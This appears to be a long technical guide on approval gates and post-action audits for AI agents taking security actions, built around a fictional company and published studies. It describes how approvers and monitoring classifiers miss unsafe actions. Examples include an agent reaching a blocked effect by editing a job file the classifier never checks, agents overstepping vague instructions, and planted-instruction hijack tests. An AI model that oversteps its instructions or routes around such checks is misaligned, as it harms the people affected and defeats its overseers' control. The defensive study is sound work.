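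*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice data into a file and asked to send the file to the auditor. The recipient was allowed, so the request looked fine to anyone who didn't know what was in the file.

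| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect and links to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

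Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the last step, which only organized that information better, is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect was a 7.9 percentage point reduction in unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The two fuller screens took about twice as long to use as the short description, and people found them more demanding.

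Half of the requests were unsafe and judging them was the volunteers' only task, so they had good reason to stay alert. An analyst who sees one wrong request in a hundred may stop reading even a well-designed screen. The statements of combined effect were also correct in this test. In a separate test, the software meant to find these effects detected 89.2% of violations. When it misses one, a reassuring summary could mislead the approver.

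For the fictional company, a good statement might be, "Deleting this rule now would stop payments, because its replacement is not active yet." The analyst should be able to open the dry run that supports it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) offers some support from a related setting. When an automated approver received a report of what each command actually did, it blocked 84.3% of harmful commands but only 1.0% of matching safe ones. It is not known whether such a report would help people as much.

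### Fewer requests

Reducing the number of approval requests is appealing, partly because people who get too many may stop answering them. Anthropic found that 62% of its coding agent's users had at some point bypassed permission requests or turned them off for shell commands.

Making actions easy to undo lets an agent ask for approval less often. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, but still asks about access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 other tasks, which had hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. The system held the changes from the remaining three for the user to review.

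Security teams can use this approach only for some actions. A firewall can hold a batch of edits until an engineer accepts them, but isolating a laptop has no similar draft stage.

People who receive fewer requests don't necessarily judge them better. Yan's third group received about 40% fewer requests than the first and let through more excessive actions. In Anthropic's experiment, participants stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and would have stopped only about 17% if their performance hadn't declined over a session. The company should cut requests to save its analysts' time, but it still needs another way to make sure they read the rest.

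### Planted test cases

A company can test how well its approvers catch bad requests by planting some that it knows to be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes this and suggests that approvers who miss planted requests could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The paper relies mainly on research into other kinds of automation. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted requests can measure how much people miss, but it doesn't show that they make people more careful.

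The company should make sure that a test action can't run even if an analyst approves it. It should also plant some correct actions that look suspicious, because otherwise an analyst could pass every test by rejecting anything unusual. It should stop the tests during a real attack.

Tests with few planted requests give only a rough estimate of how often an analyst catches wrong ones. If the company plants two wrong requests a week for ten weeks and an analyst stops 10 of the 20, the analyst's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. That is precise enough to distinguish a working check from one that stops almost nothing, but not to rank colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to do well on the measure rather than the task. Pooling results for the whole team would reduce both problems and give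 a more precise estimate.

### Rotation and second reviews

The evidence for rotating approvers is indirect. Yu and colleagues recommend limiting how many agent changes any one person reviews, but did not test this. Shorter shifts might help with the decline that Anthropic saw within a session. They would probably do less to counter trust that builds up over months. Moving approvers to other tasks for longer would leave reviews to newcomers, who may not know what rule 48 is for.

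Yu and colleagues also suggest a second look when someone approves many requests in a row. The company would have to set the number of approvals that triggers this carefully, because even a perfect approver will sometimes approve a long run of requests. If 97% of the agent's proposals are right, a perfect approver has about a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row.

A second reviewer helps only by catching wrong actions that the first one misses. Two people who each stop 13.6% of wrong actions would together stop about 25% if their errors were unrelated, but no more than 13.6% if they always missed the same actions. To keep the reviews independent, the second person shouldn't see the first decision. One practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues described a similar practice, in which at least two people have to agree before the team releases a playbook.

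Reviewing only a sample of approved actions takes less work but catches fewer mistakes. If an analyst approves 200 actions in a month and four of them are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a 35% chance of including at least one of the four, and the second reviewer still has to recognize the mistake. The company could instead send every approved firewall deletion and administrator lockout to a second person before it runs, and randomly sample the laptop isolations, where a missed mistake does less harm.

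## How well automated approvers work

In the experiment where paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, a model stopped 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. But an automated approver can assess only the information it receives, which differs among the three kinds of approver. Fixed rules compare a proposal with written conditions. Simulations and formal checks work out what the change would do. A second model reads the proposal and assesses whether it is justified. Most measurements come from coding agents, so error rates may differ for containment actions.

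### What each kind can catch

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and an attacker can't change that answer by planting text in a log. But software can't check many sensible rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looked at security instructions that developers had written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that the agent's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them. Human labels suggested the true share was much lower. The controls can't enforce "never commit secrets", for example, because they match commands, file paths and web domains but don't inspect content. Similarly, the fictional company's gate can block the deletion of any firewall rule on a protected list, but it can't enforce "never delete a rule the business still needs".

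A simulation can reveal effects that are missing from the proposal. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a common command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. Because the command follows instructions stored in the folder, it does only that in one folder but also deletes the source code in another. An approver that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

The paper tested one approver model on 102 tasks with hidden damage and 102 harmless copies. Without an approver, 71.6% of the damaging tasks ended in harm.

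| What the approver received | Damaging tasks that ended in harm | Harmless copies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the effects seen in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver prevented slightly more harm with the prediction than with the trial run. But with the prediction, it still blocked most of the harmless copies, which it could approve with confidence after a trial run.

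However, a trial shows only one run under one set of conditions. Malware that detects the test environment or waits until later would look harmless. Nobody can undo effects that leave the environment, such as a message to an outside server, so the researchers cut off the environment's network access. A security team can't test an account lockout this way, because the consequences depend on the rest of the company's network. The team needs a copy or a map of that network, which may be out of date.

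A formal check tests whether a configuration has a given property, such as that outsiders can't reach the customer database. Because it works from the configuration rather than recorded traffic, it can cover connections that nobody has tried yet, but only for the properties that someone has listed. Network engineers used such checks long before AI agents, but Bilal and colleagues caution that a network verifier being sound doesn't mean an AI agent has used it successfully.

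Simulations and formal checks can't establish whether a change is justified. A second model can consider this, for instance by reading the engineers' change tickets to see why someone created a firewall rule. But it can't use facts missing from its input, and an attacker may have written some of what it reads.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in recent versions.

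According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files needs no approval, and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because developers can review them through version control. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. Users can add fixed rules that run before the classifier, but Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that even a narrow rule allowing one command can let through a destructive option that the rule's author didn't anticipate.

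The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds tool results because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. Without those results, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

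This design would be hard to copy in a SOC. Nearly all the evidence for isolating a laptop comes from tool results, such as logs. An approver without them can't judge whether the isolation is warranted, but an approver that reads them is exposed to whatever the attacker wrote there. Claude Code partly solves this problem for commands that would discard unsaved work. Before such a command runs, the product itself checks whether there is any unsaved work and gives the classifier the answer. The company's gate could similarly look up an account's privileges or a rule's creation date and pass on only those facts.

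When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. In the early version, a session with no user present ended at that point. Now the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A security agent often runs unattended, so the company should decide in advance which analyst takes over.

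### Auto mode's error rates

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check, with instructions to block when in doubt, looks at every action that reaches the classifier. A slower check then reconsiders only the actions that the quick one flagged. Anthropic published these error rates for the early version:

| Error | Test set | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks | 10,000 actions from employees' real work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
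| False approvals | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| False approvals | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most false blocks, but it also approves some actions the quick check was right to flag. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

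The 17% rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic tuned the quick check on this set, so its 6.6% may be better than it would be on new cases.

Later versions give the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. They also add "hard deny" rules, which the user's consent can't override. One newer rule blocks certain mass deletions when the classifier can't work out what the agent would delete, and lifts the block once the agent writes out the exact location. This is a good model for a security gate because it stops the agent when information is missing. Auto mode has also become less strict about direct changes to a project's main branch, which it once blocked by default and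 now usually allows.

After some of these changes, the safety company Apollo Research repeated its simulated attacks, and the classifier missed 7% of them, down from 12%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic didn't report whether false blocks also rose.

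Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have involved different kinds of work.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions failed in auto mode. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much protection the approver added. The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

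### A test with 128 ambiguous tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 routine operations requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The researchers decided in advance which targets each request permitted, and varied how vague the request was, how many items it might cover and how sensitive the environment was. In one case, the user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and the right job has almost the same name as one the agent must leave alone.

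The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a false-approval rate of 81%.

| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% were measured on very different sets of dangerous actions. Anthropic collected actions from ordinary work that had gone too far. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so a wrong action often looked almost exactly like the right one. An approver might need to know who owns a job to tell them apart, but the classifier never receives the lookup that would reveal the owner. Anthropic had warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude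 Code*, that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous or the environment unfamiliar.

Of the 115 false approvals, 51 were file edits that the classifier never checked, because edits inside the project folder skip it. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it sometimes got the same effect by editing the file that listed the jobs or stored items. The classifier checked the other 64 actions and allowed them, so covering file edits would not have prevented those.

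The classifier blocked more actions in sensitive environments, which lowered false approvals from 88.1% to 74.7% but raised false blocks from 9.2% to 34.8%. It seems to have responded more to signs of danger than to whether the user had authorized the target.

The test covered auto mode as it was in April 2026, using four artificial environments, one agent model and a single run per request. Removing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 false approvals, and without those tasks the false approval rate would be 64%. The results are a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday use, but they show that a low error rate on ordinary work may not hold for ambiguous requests.

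Both problems could affect the fictional company. If it keeps its firewall rules in a file that software applies automatically, editing the file changes the firewall. Its gate therefore has to cover every route to a change, not just the firewall command. The gate already requires the agent to name exactly one rule, which makes the target clear, but the agent could still name the wrong rule.

### Making it harder to lower the risk than to raise it

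Auto mode's slower check can clear a flag after rereading the same material. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for coding agents. Fixed rules assess each action first. Unclear cases go to a model that compares them with known attack patterns, and the few that remain go to an AI agent that can search files but can't change anything. Only about 14% of actions reach a model.

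The model that looks for attack patterns can raise the assessed risk on its own, but it can lower that risk only with a separately validated clearance for that specific action and effect. A clearance can't remove certain serious findings. If the model fails to respond, the earlier decision stands.

Suppose a fixed rule in the company's approval gate flags the deletion of rule 48 because rule 48's purpose is unknown. A second model shouldn't be able to clear the flag just because the agent's report sounds convincing. If the gate itself fetched a record showing that rule 48's owner had asked for its removal, that would be evidence separate from the report.

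An attacker who plants misleading text then has a harder time getting a dangerous action approved. In a SOC, though, an attacker may want the gate to refuse an action, such as isolating an infected laptop, and so try to make it look risky. A higher risk assessment should therefore send an urgent containment action to a person instead of blocking it.

In tests where coding agents used malicious add-on packages, *ClawSentry* reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 33.5% and 49.7%, depending on the agent, to between 9.1% and 15.0%. Agents still completed 98.7% of ordinary tasks with clean packages. When a package was malicious, they completed the user's legitimate task 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points less often than without *ClawSentry*. The tests ran unattended, so the system blocked every case it would have referred to a person, which probably made this drop larger. These results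 cover the whole system, including a review of each package before its first use, so they don't isolate the effect of making risk harder to lower.

### Can the agent and the approver make the same mistake?

A second model adds little if it misreads a situation in the same way as the agent. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic also used for an early version of the classifier. The agent and classifier also both read the project's CLAUDE.md file, where developers write instructions, so an error there can mislead both. At the fictional company, an inventory that wrongly lists the payment server as a test machine could do the same.

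Buying the approver from another company may not solve this. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents running on different models all tended to overstep vague operations instructions. Wang and colleagues tried reviewers from five providers, and between 11.1% and 17.2% of attacks succeeded. The similar rates could mean that the rest of the system provides most of the protection, or that all five models miss the same attacks. To tell which, a team has to compare the specific attacks each reviewer missed.

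Combining checks that work in different ways is a better defense. In *Shall We Approve?*, the same approver model was far more accurate when it had evidence from a trial run. The researchers also replaced auto mode's classifier with their trial-run approver inside Claude Code. Harm on the tasks with hidden damage fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same models in both arrangements. The classifier ran on an OpenAI model, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's own version.

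Different kinds of approver can still miss some of the same bad requests. Anthropic's testers stopped six commands that the classifier had missed, but they would be expected to stop about 16 if their errors were unrelated to the classifier's. The company can measure this overlap by recording which automated checks catch each wrong request it plants for its analysts.

### One firewall change, four possible errors

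Suppose the agent again proposes to delete rule 48 because of large transfers to an unfamiliar address. The table shows which check would catch each of four possible errors.

| What is wrong | Fixed rules | Dry run and formal check | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command would delete the whole group of rules | Catch it | Catch it if they test the exact command | May catch it |
| The rule also carries payment traffic | Miss it unless the rule is on a protected list | Catch it | Misses it without traffic records |
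| The transfers are a backup that an engineer set up | Miss it | Miss it | Catches it if it receives the change ticket |
| The rule is for a system that starts next month, and nobody recorded this | Miss it | Miss it | Misses it |

For the backup, the dry run could be falsely reassuring, because it would show that deleting the rule stops only the suspicious transfers. The ticket explains the transfers, but an intruder with the engineer's password could have written it. The second model should therefore show the ticket to the analyst, who has to approve the deletion anyway, instead of deciding by itself. The analyst can then phone the engineer. The call could also uncover the unrecorded system, which the automated checks can't find because its purpose isn't in any record they use.

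## What a post-action audit can measure

Approval gates miss some mistakes because the facts that would reveal them emerge later. For example, malware analysis may show that a suspicious file was harmless, or an engineer may ask why a new system can't connect. Auditors can use this evidence to judge the changes that ran, but only if the company has defined the right outcome for each kind of change and recorded what happened.

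### A right outcome for each action

A command can succeed without achieving its purpose. Jarmak describes a restart command that returns success although the service never recovers, and argues that each class of action needs its own definition of a correct outcome. Here are possible definitions for the fictional company's three actions.

| | The change worked if | The action was right if | When auditors can tell |
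|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | The laptop can reach only the security tools | An attacker or malware was active on that laptop, and isolating it did less harm than leaving it connected | After malware analysis, usually within days |
| Disable an administrator's account | Nobody can sign in and all open sessions have ended | Someone was misusing that account, and the lockout did less harm than the misuse would have done | After the administrator has identified their own activity and the next scheduled jobs have run |
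| Delete a firewall rule | The rule is gone and the rules around it are the same | The company had no legitimate use for the rule, and deleting it exposed nothing | After a full business cycle, which may take a year |

An action can also be wrong when the attack is real. *OpenSec* scored four models on the containment actions they carried out in 40 simulated incidents each. Every model correctly identified the real threat whenever it acted, but took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, depending on the model. An auditor who asked only whether there had been an attack would have missed all these errors. The models date from 2025 and the incidents were simulated, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

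A bad outcome doesn't always mean a bad decision. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that outcomes also depend on uncertain events the decision maker can't control. If an employee's account signs in from abroad and downloads thousands of files, isolating the employee's laptop may be reasonable even if the employee turns out to be on a business trip. Conversely, an agent that mistakes a software update for malware has made a poor decision, even if the laptop happens to carry other malware.

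The company should record both whether an action turned out to be warranted and whether the decision was sound given the evidence at the time. Its threshold depends on how often actions turn out to be warranted, but engineers need to know which decisions were unsound to improve the agent.

### The record an audit needs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record of each action from the agent's proposal to its effects. The table adapts the record's fields to the isolation of one laptop and adds the score and what happened afterwards.

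| What to record | Example | What auditors can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and score | Isolate laptop 214, score 0.93 | What the agent intended and how confident it was |
| Evidence | The alert and the log entries the agent read | Whether the decision was reasonable at the time |
| Gate decision | Allowed under version 12 of the policy | Whether the gate applied the rules in force |
| Approver | The analyst's name, the time, the text on the screen and any edits, or a note that no approval was necessary | Who made the decision and what they knew |
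| Exact change | The full command, with the laptop's identifier | Whether the change that ran was the one the gate allowed |
| Result | The laptop's network status after the change | Whether the change worked |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and its tools | Which version of the agent the result applies to |
| Origin | The person or agent that started the task | Where responsibility lies |
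| Later evidence | A malware report from three days later | Whether the action was warranted |
| Reversal | An analyst released the laptop after four hours because it was clean | How long the disruption lasted and why it ended |

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditable Agents* that auditors can't decide whether an agent followed a rule if the log omits a fact the rule depends on, however many events it contains. For example, if a company's log leaves out approvers, auditors can't check whether a person approved every firewall deletion.

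Unsuccessful attempts belong in the record too. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and a person then approves a modified version. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the policy. Zeng and Yang recorded failed, refused and reverted actions for their Windows laptop, as well as successful ones.

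Recommendations differ on whether to log the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and contracts may forbid logging it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend monitoring internal reasoning along with actions. The reasoning may help engineers find out why an agent chose the wrong laptop, but it isn't evidence that the laptop had malware.

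An intruder may try to alter the log, so the agencies also recommend denying agents write access to it and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records. A hash chain adds further protection by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, which combines a hash chain with other safeguards, detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

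A hash chain can't reveal an event that never reached the log, and it can't prevent false entries after an intruder takes over the machine that writes the log. The company should therefore compare the agent's log with the firewall's. If the firewall recorded a deletion that the agent's log lacks, either the agent's log is incomplete or someone bypassed the gate.

### Approval, modification and reversal rates

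Approval rates are easy to collect but can hide serious errors. Suppose an agent makes 40 proposals to disable an account and names the wrong account every time. An analyst corrects the name and approves each proposal. The agent's approval rate is 100%, but without the corrections it would have locked out 40 innocent people.

Jarmak also recommends tracking the share of proposals that people approve without changes, which here is zero. The type of change matters too, because an analyst might only correct a typo in the ticket. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording such reviews, marks whether an edit kept the original decision or replaced it. Frequent replacements suggest the agent's judgment is poor, while frequent small edits suggest it makes sound decisions but presents them badly.

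The rates also depend on which proposals the company counts. Suppose the agent makes another 60 proposals, of which analysts approve 40, reject 12 and leave 8 unanswered. The approval rate is 67% of all proposals but 77% of those with an answer. If the log contains only actions that ran, the rate appears to be 100%. Even when the count is correct, the rate partly depends on the analysts, who may approve more readily as they get used to the agent.

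Reversals are just as hard to interpret. In *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, Microsoft tells customers to release contained devices and accounts once they have dealt with the risk and finished the investigation. Nearly every correct isolation therefore ends in a reversal. But customers also undo actions that Microsoft Defender took because of false alarms, so a count of reversals includes both correct actions and mistakes. A company auditing these actions should record whether an analyst released a laptop after removing malware or because the alarm was false.

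A low reversal rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's actions were correct. A team might not restore a deleted firewall rule because they don't know that deleting it exposed a database. Some actions can't be undone, so their reversal rate would be zero even if they were all wrong.

These rates are still useful as warnings. Jarmak points out that if unmodified approvals and rollbacks are both rising, the agent shouldn't get more autonomy, because reviewers may be approving more mistakes.

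### Outcomes nobody sees

Auditors can examine a laptop that the agent isolated. If the approval gate blocks an isolation, the laptop stays in use and probably nobody checks it for malware. The company may then know how many of its isolations were wrong but not how many infected laptops it left connected.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether they would have returned to court if released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a diagnostic method can look more or less accurate than it is because only some patients get the definitive test.

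Containment also makes outcomes hard to measure. If the agent isolates a laptop and no ransomware spreads, the agent may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one. Malware on the disk can show that the isolation was warranted, but not how many other machines the attacker would have reached, so auditors can only estimate the harm prevented.

Defender logs activity that it blocked because a device or user was contained, which gives auditors some clues. If an isolated laptop keeps trying to sign in to servers that its owner never uses, an attacker may still be active on it. But an employee who tries to open a shared folder could produce similar entries, so auditors have to check what each attempt was for.

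One partial remedy is a forensic review. Before technicians reinstall a laptop, they copy its disk and, if possible, its memory for auditors to examine. Auditors should keep firm findings separate from educated guesses. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) makes this distinction for patients whose treatment decisions hid whether they would have recovered. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for cases with known outcomes and experts' imperfect judgments for the rest.

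Running the agent in recommendation-only mode, like Microsoft's audit mode, also helps, because auditors can examine proposals at every score, including those the gate would refuse. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because analysts will isolate some of the laptops themselves, and auditors again won't see what would have happened without isolation. The results may also not apply after the model changes.

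Once the agent is acting by itself, auditors need to examine a sample of refusals. Suppose the gate refused 400 isolations in three months. Auditors examine 80 at random and find that four of the laptops were infected. That suggests about 20 missed infections in all, although the true number could be from about 7 to 46.

The same approach works for alerts that an agent dismisses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) measures how often dismissed alerts are harmless (negative predictive value). In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) describe an alert-sorting agent that learns from analysts' past decisions. For four types of alert from a real SOC, they chose instructions that missed no threats in an earlier set of alerts. On later alerts, the agent still missed no threats in three types but missed about 19% of them in the fourth. Their design checks a sample of the alerts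 the agent has closed, and a single missed threat triggers a revision of the agent's instructions.

### A sample of 1,000 isolations

If the company can't audit every action, it can examine a larger share of the doubtful ones. For example, if its agent has isolated 1,000 laptops, auditors could examine all 100 with scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and a random tenth of the 900 with higher scores.

| Score | Isolations | Audited | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
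|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–0.95 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| Above 0.95 | 900 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 9 | 18 |

The auditors found nine wrong isolations among the 190 they examined, or 4.7%. That figure overstates the overall error rate because more than half of the audited cases came from the small, low-scoring group. Each audited case in the high-scoring group represents ten isolations, so the one mistake there counts as ten, while the other eight mistakes count once each. This gives an estimate of 18 wrong isolations out of 1,000, or 1.8%.

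This estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on one mistake. At 95% confidence, the high-scoring group could contain from 1 to about 52 wrong isolations, which would put the overall error rate between 0.9% and 6.0%. The 8% rate in the low-scoring group has no sampling error because auditors checked every case. Checking them all will help in deciding later whether to change the threshold, since the cases nearest to it matter most.

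*How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the security company Expel checked random samples of its analysts' work using ISO 2859-1, an industrial inspection standard. On a typical day with about 500 alerts, reviewers examined 20 and passed the sample if they found no more than four defects. Even if 10% of all alerts had defects, the sample would pass about 96% of the time. This test may be good enough for finding incomplete investigations, but it would be far too lenient for changes that lock out administrators.

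*AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) applies the same standard to AI-written analyses at the security company InfoGuard. Reviewers separate errors that could cause real harm from errors in procedure, and set a much stricter limit for the harmful ones. Software picks cases at random each week so nobody can influence the choice, and it picks critical cases more often. The paper doesn't report how many errors the reviews found.

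PwC instead promotes an automated auditor that reviews every ticket. It argues that a 10% sample can miss systemic problems for months, and cites analysts applying a phishing playbook inconsistently in nearly a third of cases. But a random sample of even 20 phishing cases would almost certainly include some of those inconsistencies. Reviewing every ticket helps more with rare mistakes, if the automated auditor can recognize them.

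A new agent needs closer auditing because it has no track record. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing autonomous decisions.

### How little a clean record proves

If auditors find no wrong actions, the true error rate may still be too high. Suppose the agent is wrong a fraction *e* of the time. The chance that *n* independent actions are all right is

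(1 − e)ⁿ

If an agent's error rate is 1%, the chance of 299 correct actions in a row is just under 5%. So an audit needs 299 correct actions with no errors to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

| Clean cases in a row | Error rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Above 53% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

The company's agent has proposed only four firewall deletions. Even if all four were right, its true error rate could still be about 50%. Administrator lockouts are also too rare to supply 299 cases. Jarmak concludes that when failures are rare and serious, local experience may never justify giving an agent more autonomy over an action, even with a perfect record.

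Medical researchers have a similar problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* estimates the highest plausible rate by dividing three by the number of patients. It also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. If auditors check firewall deletions after one day, even 299 clean results can't rule out damage to a backup connection that the company uses once a year.

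The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every wrong action. If they recognize only 80%, the company needs 373 clean cases instead of 299. The cases must also be independent. If one piece of malware leads to 299 isolations in a morning, those cases mostly show how well the agent handles that malware.

### Keeping auditors independent

Neither the analyst who approved an action nor the team that built the agent should audit it, since both have a reason to find that the action was right. Vendors have a similar conflict of interest. Microsoft, for example, bases its 99% precision figure for Defender on its own classification of each detection as true or false. A customer that wants an independent figure has to audit the actions in its own network.

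The original verdict may also sway auditors. Jarmak suggests that reviewers give their own answer before seeing the agent's. She cites an experiment with 199 people in which measures that forced them to think for themselves reduced overreliance on AI but didn't eliminate it, and the most effective measures were the least popular.

The company could conduct each audit in three steps:

1. The auditor sees only the evidence that was available at the time, without the agent's score or explanation, and writes down what the right action would have been.
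2. The auditor sees the later evidence and decides whether the action was warranted.
3. The auditor sees the original decision and may revise the verdict, but the earlier answers stay on record.

Refused and executed isolations should go into the same queue, with the isolation itself removed from the logs where possible. Otherwise, auditors can guess the original decision from the type of case. A firewall deletion is harder to hide because the later evidence may consist of complaints about it.

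Even independent auditors make mistakes, which can greatly inflate the measured error rate when the true rate is low. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of incident-response agents, estimates that experienced analysts recognize 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Suppose auditors with the best of these rates reviewed all 1,000 isolations, of which 18 were wrong. They would catch about 14 of the 18 but also mark about 98 of the 982 correct isolations as wrong. The company would measure an error rate of about 11% instead of 1.8%.

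Auditors should do better than that because they have more evidence than analysts have during triage. The company should still have a second person check every isolation that an auditor calls wrong and a sample of those called right.

A post-action audit can also test its auditors with planted wrong cases, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends for approvers. Ordinary samples contain too few wrong actions to measure how well auditors detect them. If 2% of actions are wrong, a random sample of 100 contains about two, so missing one changes an auditor's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

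### When auditors disagree

A high rate of agreement can be misleading when most actions are right, because two auditors who passed everything would always agree but find none of the wrong actions. In an example from Jarmak, two reviewers judge 100 cases. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on 10, so they agree 90% of the time. Since each passes 90 cases, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

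Disagreement may also mean that the definitions are unclear. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) reports a review of draft labels for how reversible agent actions are, in which the final ratings matched the drafts for only 75 of 148 items. This was a single assisted review, so it can't show how often independent reviewers would agree, but it suggests that even reversibility is hard to label consistently. If the company's auditors keep disagreeing about whether a laptop with unwanted advertising software was "infected", the company should settle the definition and re-audit the affected cases.

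For other disagreements, a third auditor can read both explanations without knowing who wrote them, and ask the system's owner for missing facts. This doesn't help when the first two auditors make the same mistake. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), which studies software that sorts security alerts by severity, calls this problem "correlated agreement blindness". The third auditor should also review a random sample of cases where the first two agreed.

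Auditors will be unable to resolve some cases, for instance because a technician erased the laptop before anyone copied the disk. They should mark these "undetermined" instead of guessing. Suppose there are five such cases among the 90 high-scoring isolations in the sample, in addition to the one that was wrong. If all five were right, the overall error rate is still about 1.8%. If all five were wrong, it is (8 + 60) / 1,000, or 6.8%. The company should report both figures. Leaving the five cases out would assume that they resemble the rest, which may not be true, since an intruder who erases the evidence can make a justified isolation impossible to confirm.

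## Drift and the recalibration of thresholds

The audit of 1,000 laptop isolations covers one network, one version of the agent and one team of analysts. Any of these may change before the company uses the results. Such a change is called drift if it makes the old threshold unsuitable. Recalibration means changing the threshold, or the meaning of the score, based on audited outcomes.

### Five sources of drift

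A new threshold is the right response to only some kinds of drift.

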